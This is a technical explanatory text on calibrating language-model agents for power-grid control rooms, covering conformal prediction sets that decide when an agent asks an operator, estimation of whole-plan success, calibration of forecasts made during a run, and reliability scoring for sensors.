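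The cases must also be independent. Proposals made during the same storm are not, because they share the weather, the damaged equipment and often the same faulty measurement. Suppose that 3,000 successful proposals come from 30 storms, with 100 from each, and that outcomes within a storm have a correlation of 0.1. A standard correction for grouped data reduces them to the equivalent of about 275 independent cases. The upper limit on the failure rate is then roughly 1.1%, or 11 times the target.

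Recalibration can't make up for a shortage of cases. If the agent's highest-confidence group contained 200 proposals and all were correct, isotonic regression would assign them a confidence of 1.0, even though the data would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to 1.5%. Platt scaling can produce a figure such as 0.9995 by extrapolating beyond the cases it was fitted to, and on the operator's screen that figure would look the same as one supported by thousands of cases.

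## Giving the planner a set of options with a coverage guarantee

Recalibration corrects the probability of one proposal. Engineers can also use held-out cases to determine how many options the agent should keep. *Conformal prediction* returns a set of options that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, under stated assumptions. The agent acts if the set contains one option and asks a person if it contains several. The usual version, *split* conformal prediction, relies on held-out cases.

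### The procedure

1. Collect *n* past cases and mark the correct option in each.
2. Give each case a score, equal to one minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct option. A high score means that the model rated the right answer as unlikely.
3. Choose a tolerated error rate ε and sort the scores. The threshold *q* is the *k*-th smallest score, where *k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.
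4. In a new case, keep every option with a probability of at least 1 − *q*.
5. Act if one option is left, and ask if there are several.

Suppose a control room has 99 calibration cases of line overloads and an error tolerance of 10%. Then *k* = 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th smallest score is 0.80, options with a probability of 0.20 or more stay in the set. In a new overload, the model assigns probabilities of 0.62 to A (changing generator output), 0.25 to B (reconfiguring the substation), 0.08 to C (disconnecting customers) and 0.05 to D (none of these). A and B remain, so the agent asks the operator to choose between them. If the probabilities were instead 0.85, 0.10, 0.03 and 0.02, only A would remain and the agent would act.

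The 90% comes from a counting argument. Suppose the new overload arises in the same way as the 99 calibration cases. Its score is unknown until the correct option is known, but it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all 100 scores are ranked. The set misses the correct option only if the score falls in one of the top ten places, which has a probability of 10%.

The "+ 1" in the formula counts the new case. With 50 calibration cases and a 90% target, the formula gives the 46th smallest score. The set then contains the correct option in 46/51, or 90.2%, of cases, a share called *coverage*. Without the "+ 1", the formula would give the 45th smallest score, and coverage would be only 45/51, or 88%.

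This argument doesn't require the model's probabilities to be accurate. A poor model has high scores on the calibration cases, which raises the threshold and enlarges the sets until they contain the correct option often enough. A simpler method would add options, from most to least probable, until their probabilities total at least 90%. In the overload case, A and B total only 87%, so the set would also include C, disconnecting customers. That method reliably reaches 90% coverage only if the probabilities are calibrated.

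### KnowNo, the first planner of this kind

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced conformal prediction to planning with language models. Its system, KnowNo, gives the model an instruction and a text description of the objects in view. For example, the instruction might be "place the bowl in the microwave" when there are two bowls, one of them metal. The model writes four different next steps. A program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", shuffles the list and asks the model for the letter of the correct option. KnowNo then applies the procedure above to the model's probabilities for the five letters. If several options remain, a person picks one or stops the robot.

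Scoring each option's letter removes the effect of length. When the researchers scored the full text of each option instead, the robot needed help in 32% of the simulated tasks with unclear object names, compared with 18% for letters. In tasks with unclear quantities, where the options varied most in length, the help rate rose from 79% to 100%.

Each experiment used 400 calibration cases and Google's PaLM-2L model. The table shows the results on two physical robots. The cumulative method adds options until their total probability reaches a set level. The researchers adjusted this method to match KnowNo's rate of correct plans.

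| Task and target | Method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food items in several steps, 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| | Cumulative | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen tasks in one step, 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| | Cumulative | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

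KnowNo met both targets for correct plans and asked for help less often than the cumulative method. But the success rates are for the robot working with a person who always answers correctly. In the sorting task, the robot asked for help at least once in 92% of trials. Many of the instructions were deliberately ambiguous, so these help rates don't predict how often a control-room agent would ask.

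In the kitchen, the robot planned more tasks correctly than it completed because only about 86% of its actions succeeded. The guarantee covers the choice of action, not its execution, so a breaker that fails to open would cause the same kind of shortfall.

GPT-3.5, a weaker model, asked for help more often. It was biased towards the letters D and E, whatever options they stood for. Its plans were still correct in 87% of kitchen tasks, but it asked for help in 86% of them. This comparison did not use the physical robot.

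Agreement among repeated runs could replace the token probabilities, but Ren and colleagues found that in some cases the model didn't pick the correct option in any of 20 runs with different prompts. If this happened in more than a tenth of the calibration cases, the threshold for a 10% error target would be 1, and every set would contain every option.

### What the guarantee covers

The 90% is an average over many cases like the calibration cases. It doesn't mean that the set {A, B} has a 90% chance of containing the right option in this particular overload, which may be much harder than most.

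The coverage guarantee is also an average over the calibration sets a control room might have collected. A utility calibrates once and keeps the threshold, so its real coverage depends on which cases it drew. With 99 cases and a 10% error target, that coverage has a standard deviation of about three percentage points, and one utility in a hundred would fall below about 82%. Ren and colleagues correct for this by calibrating to a stricter target, chosen so that the promised coverage holds for 99% of possible calibration sets. By their formula, a utility with 400 cases would have to calibrate to an error target of about 11% to promise an error rate of at most 15%.

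More importantly for a control room, the guarantee doesn't give the accuracy of the actions the agent takes alone. Suppose that in 1,000 overloads the agent has one option left and acts alone 400 times, and asks the operator the other 600 times. A 10% error rate allows the right option to be missing 100 times. If all 100 fell among the 400, one in four of the agent's unassisted actions would be wrong and the guarantee would still hold. The operator may notice the omission when the agent asks, but can't when it acts alone. Engineers therefore have to measure the accuracy of unassisted actions separately.

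Sets can also meet an average coverage target while missing rare events. If disconnecting customers (option C) is right in 5% of overloads, sets that never include C could still reach 95% coverage. Engineers can compute a separate threshold for each option from the cases in which it was correct. But C would be correct in only about five of 99 cases, which is too few for a 10% error target, so every set would have to include C.

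Coverage also does not make an option safe. B is in the set because the model gave it a probability of at least 0.20, and the procedure does not check what B would do to the grid. If A is correct, B may overload another line. Even when the set contains only one option, that option can be harmful.

### Plans of several steps

The counting argument assumes that the order of the cases doesn't matter, which isn't true of the steps in a plan. Lin and colleagues point out that many uncertainty methods assume independent data from a fixed source, an assumption that generally fails for agents that interact with an environment. Once the agent has opened a breaker, every later question to the model is about a grid that the agent has changed.

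One remedy is the *union bound*. The probability that at least one of several steps goes wrong is never greater than the sum of their separate error probabilities, however the steps depend on each other. To keep the total error of a ten-step plan below 10%, engineers can allow each step 1%:

P(at least one error) ≤ 10 × 0.01 = 0.10

At a 1% error rate per step, *k* is 0.99 × (*n* + 1), rounded up. With 98 calibration cases for a step, *k* is 99, but there is no 99th score, so the set must keep every option to preserve its coverage. The set needs at least 99 cases before it can exclude any option.

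Even 99 cases may not be enough for useful sets, because the threshold is then the largest of the 99 scores. If the model gave the correct option a probability of 0.03 in a single calibration case, every option with a probability of 0.03 or more would stay in the set, including all four in the overload case. The minimum number of cases is 1/ε − 1, so a total error of 1% over ten steps would require at least 999 cases.

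Ren and colleagues consider this approach too conservative and calibrate on whole plans instead. A recorded plan's score is one minus the lowest probability the model gave to any of its correct actions. If those probabilities were 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7 in a three-step plan, the score is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. They rank these scores to set a threshold, which the agent applies at every step. The agent doesn't need to know the later steps in advance, because the lowest probability in a plan passes the threshold exactly when every step does. With 99 recorded plans and a 10% error target, the threshold is the 90th smallest score, so a single bad case no longer determines it.

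Longer plans still require higher coverage at each step. If difficult steps occurred independently, covering a ten-step plan 90% of the time would require the sets to contain the correct action at about 99% of steps, since 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90. This is almost as strict as the union bound. Whole-plan calibration helps more when the difficult steps are concentrated in the same few plans. Lin and colleagues found that errors at different steps were linked in recorded runs of four models, which suggests that whole-plan calibration would offer some benefit.

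Whole-plan calibration assumes the new plan comes from the same source as the recorded ones. It also assumes the person answers every question correctly, because the recorded plans contain only correct earlier actions. A control-room operator who picks the wrong breaker puts the agent in a situation that the calibration data don't represent. If several actions are acceptable, the operator has to choose the one the model rated highest, as in the recorded plans, even if they have good reasons to prefer another.

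### Longer missions and teams of robots

In *Conformal Temporal Logic Planning using Large Language Models*, Wang, Tong and colleagues (2023) reduced the number of questions put to a person by splitting the planning between a conventional planner and a language model. Their system, HERACLEs, represents a mission in linear temporal logic, a formal language that can express requirements such as "deliver the pen, but only after the apple". The conventional planner works out which sub-task may come next, and the language model plans the steps within it. If the model is left with several possible actions, the system first looks for another sub-task and asks a person only if there is none.

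In 111 simulated delivery missions with 17 possible actions at each step, HERACLEs with Llama 3-8b produced correct plans for 91% of missions at a 90% target and 98.1% at a 95% target. Its help rates were 20% and 24%, compared with 67% and 71% for KnowNo on the same missions. The difference was larger with Llama 2-13b, where the help rates were 9% and 12% for HERACLEs, compared with 81% and 87% for KnowNo.

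The advantage depended on how finely the researchers had divided the mission beforehand. The help rate was 10% when they wrote the four deliveries as four sub-tasks and 85% when they wrote the same deliveries as one. A control room's written switching procedures might provide a similar division, but the researchers didn't test that.

HERACLEs used only 20 recorded missions for each calibration, but it drew a new set for every test mission and repeated the process 100 times. The results therefore confirm the average guarantee, but they don't show how far a utility with one set of 20 cases could be from its target.

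*Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024) extended the method to teams. If 15 robots each have 28 possible actions, there are about 5 × 10²¹ joint decisions, far too many to score. In the paper's system, S-ATLAS, the robots choose in turn, with access to the earlier choices, so a team decision takes 15 multiple-choice questions with 28 options each.

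In 110 simulated household missions with GPT-3.5, S-ATLAS produced correct plans in 94.6% of cases at a 90% target and 96.6% at a 95% target. The robots needed help with 4.4% of decisions at the 90% target and 8.1% at the 95% target. Weaker models again needed more help, with rates at the 95% target of 15.6% for Llama 3-8b and 40% for Llama 2-7b.

S-ATLAS also lets an uncertain robot ask the team to choose again in a different order. In two of five missions tested, this left a single option. S-ATLAS argues that the guarantee still holds because the calibration missions can use varying orders too. But a robot that retries until one option remains is selecting its set by size, which the counting argument doesn't cover. A cautious bound would add the error rates of all attempts, so one retry could raise the bound from 10% to 20%. The success-rate tests didn't allow retries. A similar concern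 applies to HERACLEs when it changes the sub-task after an uncertain result.

### Training the model to leave fewer options

If the model's probabilities are accurate, conformal sets are the smallest possible on average for a given coverage, so improving the model should reduce the number of questions. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) trained a model with this aim.

Ordinary fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a task, raises the probability of the correct action. CoFineLLM adds a penalty for wrong actions that remain in the set. Let δ = 1 − *q* be the lowest probability with which an option can stay. The penalty is approximately

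max(*p*(strongest wrong option) − δ, 0)

when the correct option is in the set, and zero when it is not. In the overload case, if A is correct, the penalty is 0.25 − 0.20 = 0.05, and training lowers the probability of B. Because there is no penalty while the correct option is outside the set, the model first learns to choose correctly and then to exclude alternatives. The threshold changes along with the model, so the method recalculates it at intervals during training.

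The researchers tested the small model Gemma3-1B in a simulated world of 36 squares, with six possible actions and a 95% coverage target. Before training, it needed help at every step. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced this to 12.7% of steps, and adding the penalty reduced it to 9.7%. Most of the improvement therefore came from ordinary fine-tuning. Coverage was 98.7% with either method.

The share of missions completed without any question rose from 41% to 50%. Asking for help at one step in ten thus still interrupted half of the missions. The penalty also reduced the help rate less at stricter targets, from 3.7% to 1.0% at an 85% target but only from 14.4% to 13.3% at a 96% target.

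### A missing correct option

The set can only include options from the list of candidates. HERACLEs and S-ATLAS avoid omissions by listing every action available to a robot. A substation with 20 breakers has about a million combinations of open and closed positions, so an agent would probably have to generate a short list, as KnowNo does.

Such a list is less likely to contain a valid option when the problem is harder. Wang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write four possible joint decisions for a team of robots at each step. At least one was valid in 95% of steps with one robot, 48% with three and 20% with ten. Longer lists hardly helped. With three robots, lists of six, eight and ten options contained a valid decision in 52%, 48% and 48% of steps.

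KnowNo's fifth option, "an option not listed here", restores the guarantee in a limited sense because it is correct when the others are all wrong. Option D does the same in the overload case. But a set containing only D includes no action, so the agent must hand the decision to a person. If this happens in most emergencies, the agent contributes very little, even though coverage may be perfect.

### Changed conditions

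All of these experiments used robots or simulated worlds, and none tested conformal prediction on a power grid or in a plant. A utility would need its own calibration cases. At one overload a week, 99 cases would take almost two years to collect, and the grid might change in the meantime.

The procedure does not warn the operator when conditions change. Suppose an ice storm doubles the share of cases in which the correct option has a probability below 0.20. The error rate would double from 10% to 20%, but the sets on the operator's screen might look the same.

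CoFineLLM did well in one test under changed conditions. Wang and colleagues kept its original threshold and ran 80 missions in a smaller world with different objects. Coverage was 98.1%, and the help rate was 6%, compared with 11.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. But the missions were the same four types as before, and the method doesn't guarantee that coverage would hold under a larger change.

*Weighting* gives more influence to the calibration cases that resemble the new conditions. Suppose 19 of the 99 cases come from storms and the control room now expects only storms. The other 80 cases receive no weight, and the threshold for a 10% error is the 18th smallest of the 19 storm scores. Weighting assumes that engineers know how the mix of conditions has changed, and that the relation between the model's scores and the correct options has stayed the same within each condition. It also can't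 correct for ice storms if the calibration data contain none.

*Robust conformal prediction* enlarges the sets enough to maintain coverage for any distribution of cases within a stated distance of the original. The HERACLEs paper by Wang and colleagues suggests it as a remedy but doesn't test it. Engineers would have to specify in advance how different an emergency could be from past cases.

*Online adjustment* changes the threshold as results arrive. In a common version, the error rate used for the next set is

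ε(next) = ε(current) + γ × (target − miss),

where *miss* is 1 if the last set lacked the correct option and 0 otherwise. With a target of 0.10 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the working error rate by 0.009, which makes later sets larger. A success raises it by 0.001. Over a long enough period, the share of misses approaches 10% even if conditions change.

This method needs many decisions and the correct answer after each one, including those the agent made alone. By a standard bound, guaranteeing an average within five percentage points of the target would take about 1,800 decisions, which is 35 years at one overload a week. A larger γ makes the method adapt faster but makes the set sizes less stable. The guarantee also applies only to the long-run average, so the agent could make many errors during one storm and still meet its target over the following months.

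## Estimating whether a whole plan will succeed

Operators need to know how likely the whole plan is to succeed before they approve the first switching step. They also need to know this while the plan is running, because they cannot reverse some of the steps. Conformal sets do not provide this probability, even if they contain the right action at every step.

Suppose each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, and one failed step ruins the plan. A plan of *n* steps then succeeds with probability 0.99ⁿ, which is about 90% for 10 steps, 61% for 50 and 37% for 100. For a 100-step plan to succeed 90% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.9% of the time.

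Real plans often break both assumptions. An agent can sometimes repeat a failed study or reverse a wrong switching operation, so the plan may still succeed after an error. Steps also tend to rely on the same information, so they succeed or fail together.

### Why calibrated steps do not make a calibrated plan

Lin and colleagues use a fair coin to show that multiplying calibrated step confidences can give the wrong probability that a plan will succeed. Suppose a plan has two steps, and both succeed only if a single toss lands heads. Each step succeeds half the time, so an agent that gives each one a confidence of 0.5 is calibrated. The product of the two confidences is 0.25, but the plan succeeds half the time. If the second step instead succeeds only on tails, the step confidences are still calibrated and their product is still 0.25, but the plan never succeeds.

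For two steps with success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, the exact probability is

P(both succeed) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If two steps each have a success rate of 0.9 and their outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, the probability that both steps succeed is 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.855, compared with 0.81 if the steps are independent. An engineer who doesn't know the correlation can conclude only that the probability is between 0.80 and 0.90.

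Positive correlation is more likely in practice. In the overload case, the agent might take a breaker's status from the outage schedule and use it both to choose a switching order and to calculate the power flows. If the schedule is out of date, both steps fail. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the general pattern, in which a system takes a result based on weak evidence and stores it, feeds it to a tool, or uses it to justify later decisions.

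The probability that a whole plan succeeds is exactly the product of each step's probability of success given that all earlier steps succeeded, even when the steps depend on each other. In the example, the second step succeeds 95% of the time after a successful first step, so both steps succeed with probability 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. But engineers can estimate these conditional rates only from plans with no earlier failure, and fewer of those remain at each later step. If 5% of the remaining plans fail at each step, only about 358 of 1,000 recorded plans reach step 21 without a failure.

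The error from ignoring dependence between steps also grows over a long plan. Suppose a step succeeds 90% of the time overall, and its success has a correlation of 0.1 with the plan having had no earlier failures. By a formula from Lin and colleagues, the step succeeds 91% of the time in plans with no earlier failures if 90% of plans have reached it without one, but 96% of the time if only 20% have.

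The estimate also depends on what counts as a successful step. Opening breaker 12 may achieve its immediate purpose but make the next operation impossible. If engineers count a step as successful only when the plan can still be completed afterwards, a plan succeeds exactly when all its steps do, and the second coin example no longer applies. But nobody can observe at the time whether the plan can still succeed, so the agent would have to estimate the same probability that the engineers wanted to calculate.

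### Overconfident steps and linked outcomes

Multiplying step confidences to estimate a plan's chance of success can give too high a figure if the agent is overconfident, or too low a figure if the steps' outcomes are positively correlated. Suppose an agent states a confidence of 0.98 for each of ten steps that actually succeed 95% of the time. The product of the stated values is 0.82, while the product of the true rates is only 0.60. But if the outcomes are positively correlated, the plan's real chance of success is higher than 0.60. The two errors may partly cancel, but an engineer can't rely on that.

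Lin and colleagues measured how overconfidence in individual steps and dependence between steps affect estimates of whole-plan success. In one experiment, a model answered chains of four unrelated questions, with 150 chains in each of four conditions. The calibration error was 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers and 0.36 to 0.53 for the product of the confidences in a chain. In the only condition where errors were measurably correlated, overconfidence contributed 0.468 to the error of the product, while dependence shifted it by only 0.048. A trained model that combined the same step confidences removed most of the error without using any information about dependence. For short plans like these, correcting the step confidences would help more than modelling the dependence between steps.

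Dependence between steps had a larger effect in the household simulation ALFWorld, where each action changes what the agent sees next. For the small model Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the measured success rates of the first 20 steps gave an expected 49.0% of runs with no failed step, but the actual share was 62.2%. After 50 steps, the expected share was 13.9% and the actual share was 27.4%. Overconfidence did not cause these gaps, because the calculation used measured success rates.

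### Combining the scores of separate steps

*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) considers using the last, the average or the lowest step confidence as the confidence for the whole plan. For a plan with step confidences of 0.95, 0.60, 0.95 and 0.90, these are 0.90, 0.85 and 0.60. If the four numbers are the true success rates of the steps, the probability that all four succeed can't exceed 0.60, because the second step alone fails 40% of the time, so the last value and the average are too high. The lowest value is correct only if the other steps always succeed when the second one does. If the steps are independent, the probability is the product of the four numbers, about 0.49.

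Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, give more weight to steps at which the agent appears to be going astray. SAUP stands for Situation Awareness Uncertainty Propagation. It calculates

*U*(plan) = √( (1/*N*) Σ (*W*ᵢ*U*ᵢ)² ),

where *U*ᵢ is the uncertainty of step *i*, taken from its token probabilities, and *W*ᵢ is the weight. Suppose that four steps have uncertainties of 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.1. With equal weights of 1 the result is 0.31, and doubling the weight of the third step raises it to 0.61.

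The weights depend on two distances that a language model computes. One measures how far the run has moved from the original question, and the other measures how poorly the latest observation fits the action that produced it. The main version uses a hidden Markov model, which is a statistical model of a state that nobody can observe directly, to infer from these distances whether the run is on course, moderately off course or far off course. To train this model, people have to label the steps of past runs by hand.

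Zhao and colleagues tested SAUP on agents that answered questions using web searches. The largest improvements were on StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that require several unstated reasoning steps. With Llama 3 8B, SAUP reached an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.60 for the best single-step method and 0.58 for the same formula with equal weights. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles, the AUROC with GPT-4o rose only from 0.772 to 0.778.

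Training on the hand-labelled data improved AUROC only slightly. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and dataset, AUROC was 0.735 for the trained version and 0.726 for a version that used the distances directly as weights. A utility could therefore start without labelled steps.

Engineers would still have to use past cases to convert a SAUP score into a probability. The formula also averages uncertainty over the steps. If every step is equally uncertain, a 100-step plan gets the same score as a 10-step plan, although the longer one is much more likely to fail.

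Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, measure how much uncertainty a step inherits from earlier decisions. Their method splits the entropy of a decision into two parts:

uncertainty of a step = uncertainty once the earlier decisions are known + uncertainty inherited from them

Suppose an agent is equally likely to read an unclear alarm as referring to line 4 or line 7, and then always runs a power-flow study for the line it chose. A single-step method finds no uncertainty in the second decision, because the agent would always choose the same study given its reading of the alarm. But the second decision inherits one bit of uncertainty from the first, since the choice of study depends entirely on that reading.

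UProp estimates the inherited part by sampling several decisions at the first step, picking one at random, continuing from there and sampling again at each later step. It repeats this for several complete runs. Inherited uncertainty is high when the alternatives at earlier steps differed widely from the decision the agent followed. Duan and colleagues tested the method on question answering and operating-system tasks with models including GPT-4.1-Nano and DeepSeek-V3. They report AUROC gains of 2.3% to 11% over single-step methods whose scores they combined across steps.

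UProp needs many more model runs than SAUP. Lin and colleagues point out that repeating a run that sends a message or deletes a file changes the environment. An agent cannot open a real breaker ten times to sample its next decision, so a utility could use UProp only in a simulator. UProp also assumes that the agent's past decisions fully determine what its tools return, but on a real grid, demand may change between two identical queries.

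SAUP and UProp treat choosing a tool, filling in its inputs and interpreting its result as a single step. Mao (2026), in *Thesis Proposal*, argues that these activities fail in different ways and proposes tracking confidence in each separately. When a tool returns an unexpected result, Mao would also multiply the confidence carried over from earlier steps by the probability the agent had assigned to that kind of result. For example, if the carried-over confidence was 0.9 and the agent had assigned a probability of 0.1 to the power-flow solver failing, a failure would reduce that confidence to 0.09 before it is averaged with the confidence of the new step. The idea is promising for control rooms, but Mao's first results come from reasoning problems without tools.

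### Learning from complete runs

Engineers can also fit an estimator to complete past runs, so that it learns from their outcomes how the steps relate. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) introduces such a method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), which collects the log-probabilities of the tokens in every action. It summarises how these values change over the run and how much they fluctuate, and a simple model converts the summary into a probability of success. Lin and colleagues report that, in tests on eight benchmarks, the estimates can be calibrated and can also separate successes from failures.

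HTC needs only one run per plan and a label for the final outcome, so nobody has to judge the individual steps. But it also requires token probabilities, and it makes its estimate from a finished run. To get a warning before a breaker moves, a control room would have to run the plan in a simulator first or refit HTC on unfinished runs.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) models an agent as a Markov chain, which moves between a few states with fixed probabilities until it reaches success or failure. Engineers estimate these probabilities from recorded runs. If *Q* contains the probabilities of moving between the working states and **b** the probabilities of moving from each one directly to success, the chances of eventual success are

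**r** = (*I* − *Q*)⁻¹**b**,

where *I* is the identity matrix.

Suppose an agent in the overload case is either studying the grid or switching breakers. After a study, it runs another one 20% of the time, starts switching 70% of the time and fails 10% of the time. After a switching step, it succeeds 80% of the time, returns to studying 10% of the time and fails 10% of the time. The formula gives a 77% chance of eventual success for an agent that is studying and 88% for one that is switching.

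This calculation allows for repeated steps, unlike a product of step confidences. It can also account for a deadline, because *Measuring the Unmeasurable* defines reliability as the probability of success within a given number of steps. If each step takes three minutes, only three fit into the available ten minutes, and the chance of success from the studying state falls from 77% to 67%.

A Markov chain can't distinguish between runs that are in the same state. An agent switching the wrong line is in the same state as one switching the right line, unless the engineers have defined separate states for them. They often can't, because the mistake is invisible at the time. Lin and colleagues note that the method's validity depends on the choice of states.

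### Predicting the outcome of customer-service tasks

Oh and colleagues tested confidence measures on τ²-bench customer-service tasks, in which an agent talked to a simulated customer and used tools to look up and change records. They combined each measure over all of the agent's turns and compared the result with whether the task succeeded. The last three columns give the AUROC.

| Model and task | Tasks completed | Token log-probability | Token entropy | Stated confidence |
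|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, retail | 50.9% | 0.597 | 0.580 | 0.575 |
| GPT-4.1, telecom | 51.7% | 0.624 | 0.611 | 0.685 |
| Kimi-K2.5, retail | 44.7% | 0.469 | 0.468 | 0.523 |
| Kimi-K2.5, telecom | 96.5% | 0.645 | 0.664 | 0.580 |

The values range from 0.47 to 0.69. The measures had a statistically significant rank correlation with the outcome only for GPT-4.1 on telecom tasks. No measure was best throughout. On telecom tasks, stated confidence did best for GPT-4.1 and worst for Kimi-K2.5.

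These measures include only the uncertainty of the agent's own messages and actions. Oh and colleagues argue that the uncertainty of a whole run should also include the customer's request and the replies from customers and tools. Even that total wouldn't be a probability of failure, because an agent can be uncertain between actions that would both work. For example, an agent equally likely to raise the output of either of two suitable generators has one bit of uncertainty, but neither choice would cause the plan to fail.

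### Forecasts made during a run

Lin and colleagues propose the *trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error* (TC-ECE) to test forecasts made during a run. At each checkpoint, the agent states the probability that the whole task will succeed. Researchers later compare these forecasts with the final outcomes, using the ordinary expected calibration error formula. The forecasts from a run with five checkpoints all share one outcome, so they are not independent, and margins of error have to be based on whole runs.

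In the first experiment, the model Qwen2.5-32B answered 300 HotpotQA questions in at most six steps each, 65.7% of them correctly, and made 954 forecasts. Their TC-ECE was 0.125. A baseline that used only the step number, predicting success from how often other runs had succeeded from that step, had a lower error of 0.046. The 95% interval for the difference, −0.001 to 0.127, just included zero, so the experiment doesn't establish that the baseline was better.

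The baseline was also poor at identifying failures, with an AUROC of 0.562, compared with 0.591 for the stated forecasts. The product of the agent's step confidences did better than either, at 0.630. Its advantage over the baseline remained significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

The pooled error of 0.125 hid a large change during the runs. At step 1, the average forecast was 0.166 below the actual success rate. The difference moved upward at every step, and by step 6 the average forecast was 0.320 too high. The forecasts hardly changed, since these gaps imply an average of about 0.49 at step 1 and 0.45 at step 6. But the success rate was 65.7% for all runs and only 13.3% for those that reached step 6. The agent did not account for longer searches being less likely to succeed. Only 15 runs reached step 6, so the size of the final gap is uncertain.

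Ordinary recalibration, with a single isotonic regression for all steps, lowered the TC-ECE to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. Control-room operators who looked only at the pooled figure would conclude that the forecasts were nearly perfect, even though the forecasts were still far too high in the runs most likely to fail.

Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with Gemini 3.1 Pro, a commercial frontier model. They also ran longer tests, of up to 50 steps, in ALFWorld with two small open models. A positive gap in the table means the forecasts were too high. For ALFWorld, "early" and "late" refer to the first and last ten steps.

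| Task and model | Tasks completed | TC-ECE of stated forecasts | Early gap | Late gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 65.7% | 0.125 | −0.096 | +0.286 |
| HotpotQA, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.7% | 0.248 | +0.245 | +0.608 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 51.4% | 0.209 | −0.117 | +0.420 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 31.7% | 0.650 | +0.301 | +0.832 |

All four agents were overconfident late in their runs, and the gap between their confidence and their actual results was larger than at the start. Gemini answered more questions correctly than Qwen2.5-32B but had about twice the calibration error, so a more capable model doesn't necessarily make better forecasts. Gemini's late gap was calculated from only 13 forecasts.

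The forecasts were more informative than the step number on some tasks but not others. Gemini's runs were short and similar in length, so the step number ranked them no better than chance (AUROC 0.495), and its stated forecasts did significantly better. In ALFWorld, successful runs tended to end early, while failing ones continued towards the limit. The step number reached an AUROC of 0.755 for Qwen's runs and 0.768 for Llama's, compared with 0.533 and 0.293 for the stated forecasts. Llama's forecasts were worse than chance because it tended to give higher probabilities of success to the runs that failed. Recalibration reduced their TC-ECE to below 0.001, but only by giving nearly every run the same probability.

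The comparison with the step number is fair only if the baseline uses information available at that point in the run. In the HotpotQA experiment with Qwen2.5-32B, a baseline that used each run's final length as well as the step number reached an AUROC of 0.645. No operator could use this baseline, because the final length is unknown while the agent is still working.

Agents in ALFWorld may also have little time to recover from an error. Lin and colleagues used its built-in planner, which can calculate how far each state is from the goal, to find the first step that increased this distance. In runs with such an error, it came on average about 35% of the way through for Qwen and 20% for Llama. Both models stated a confidence of about 0.85 in that action. In roughly 60% of these runs, the agent later returned to its earlier distance from the goal, but only 10% of the Qwen runs and 8% of the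 Llama runs succeeded, because the agents had used too many of their 50 steps undoing the error. A control-room agent with ten minutes to relieve a line could similarly run out of time, even if every wrong action were reversible.

### Testing whole plans on infrastructure

The agents in these experiments answered questions, operated a computer, served simulated customers or moved objects around simulated houses. None of the experiments involved infrastructure. A utility should still check for late overconfidence, because it appeared in two very different tasks, but the gap could be quite different in size on a grid.

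A utility could run its agent on simulated overloads, record a forecast at every step and compare the forecasts with the outcomes. It might not need many runs to correct the average error. Estimators fitted to the outcomes of only 25 HotpotQA runs had a lower TC-ECE than the raw forecasts in about three quarters of repeated trials, and those fitted to 200 runs almost always did. The additional outcomes did not make the estimators better at identifying which runs would fail.

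Correcting the late steps separately would take far more runs. Only one in twenty HotpotQA runs reached step 6. At that rate, a utility would have to simulate about 2,000 plans to get 100 forecasts from that step.

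## Weighing sensors, tools and other agents by their reliability

An agent's forecast of success depends on what its sensors and tools report. Suppose an agent picks the right option in 95% of overloads when its measurements are true. When the reading for the overloaded line is false, the right option is D (none of these), and the agent never picks it. If 5% of these readings are false, the agent is right 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, of the time, so a calibrated agent would state a confidence of 0.90. If a damaged communication link later makes 40% of the readings false, the agent will be right only 57% of the time, but it will still state 0.90 because the false readings look like true ones.

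An agent's inputs can be wrong because an outage schedule is out of date, a sensor has drifted or stuck at one value, or an attacker has falsified a reading. Zhang and colleagues describe a medical facility that adopts an ultrasound device whose measurements are higher on average than those the model learned from. An agent with unchanged thresholds then reports healthy patients as abnormal. Replacing a current sensor on a grid could cause the same problem. Engineers therefore need a separate reliability estimate for each source, which they can lower when the source changes.

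### Counting agreements with an independent check

A trust estimate starts with a check that doesn't depend on the source. For a current sensor, the check could compare its reading with one from the sensor at the other end of the line or with a value from a simulator. Engineers decide how close the two values must be, for example within 2%, and count the agreements *r* and the disagreements *s*.

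They could use the share of agreements as the estimate, but then a sensor with four agreements and no disagreements would count as perfect. The *Beta model* avoids this by treating the source's reliability *R* as unknown. If every value from 0 to 1 was equally likely at the start, the probability density after the comparisons is proportional to *R*ʳ(1 − *R*)ˢ. Its mean is

(*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2)

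A sensor with 48 agreements and 2 disagreements has a mean estimated reliability of 49/52, or 0.942. A sensor with 4 agreements and no disagreements has a mean of 5/6, or 0.833. The second estimate is also less certain because it is based on fewer observations. There is a 5% chance that the first sensor's reliability is below 0.88, and a 5% chance that the second sensor's is below 0.55.

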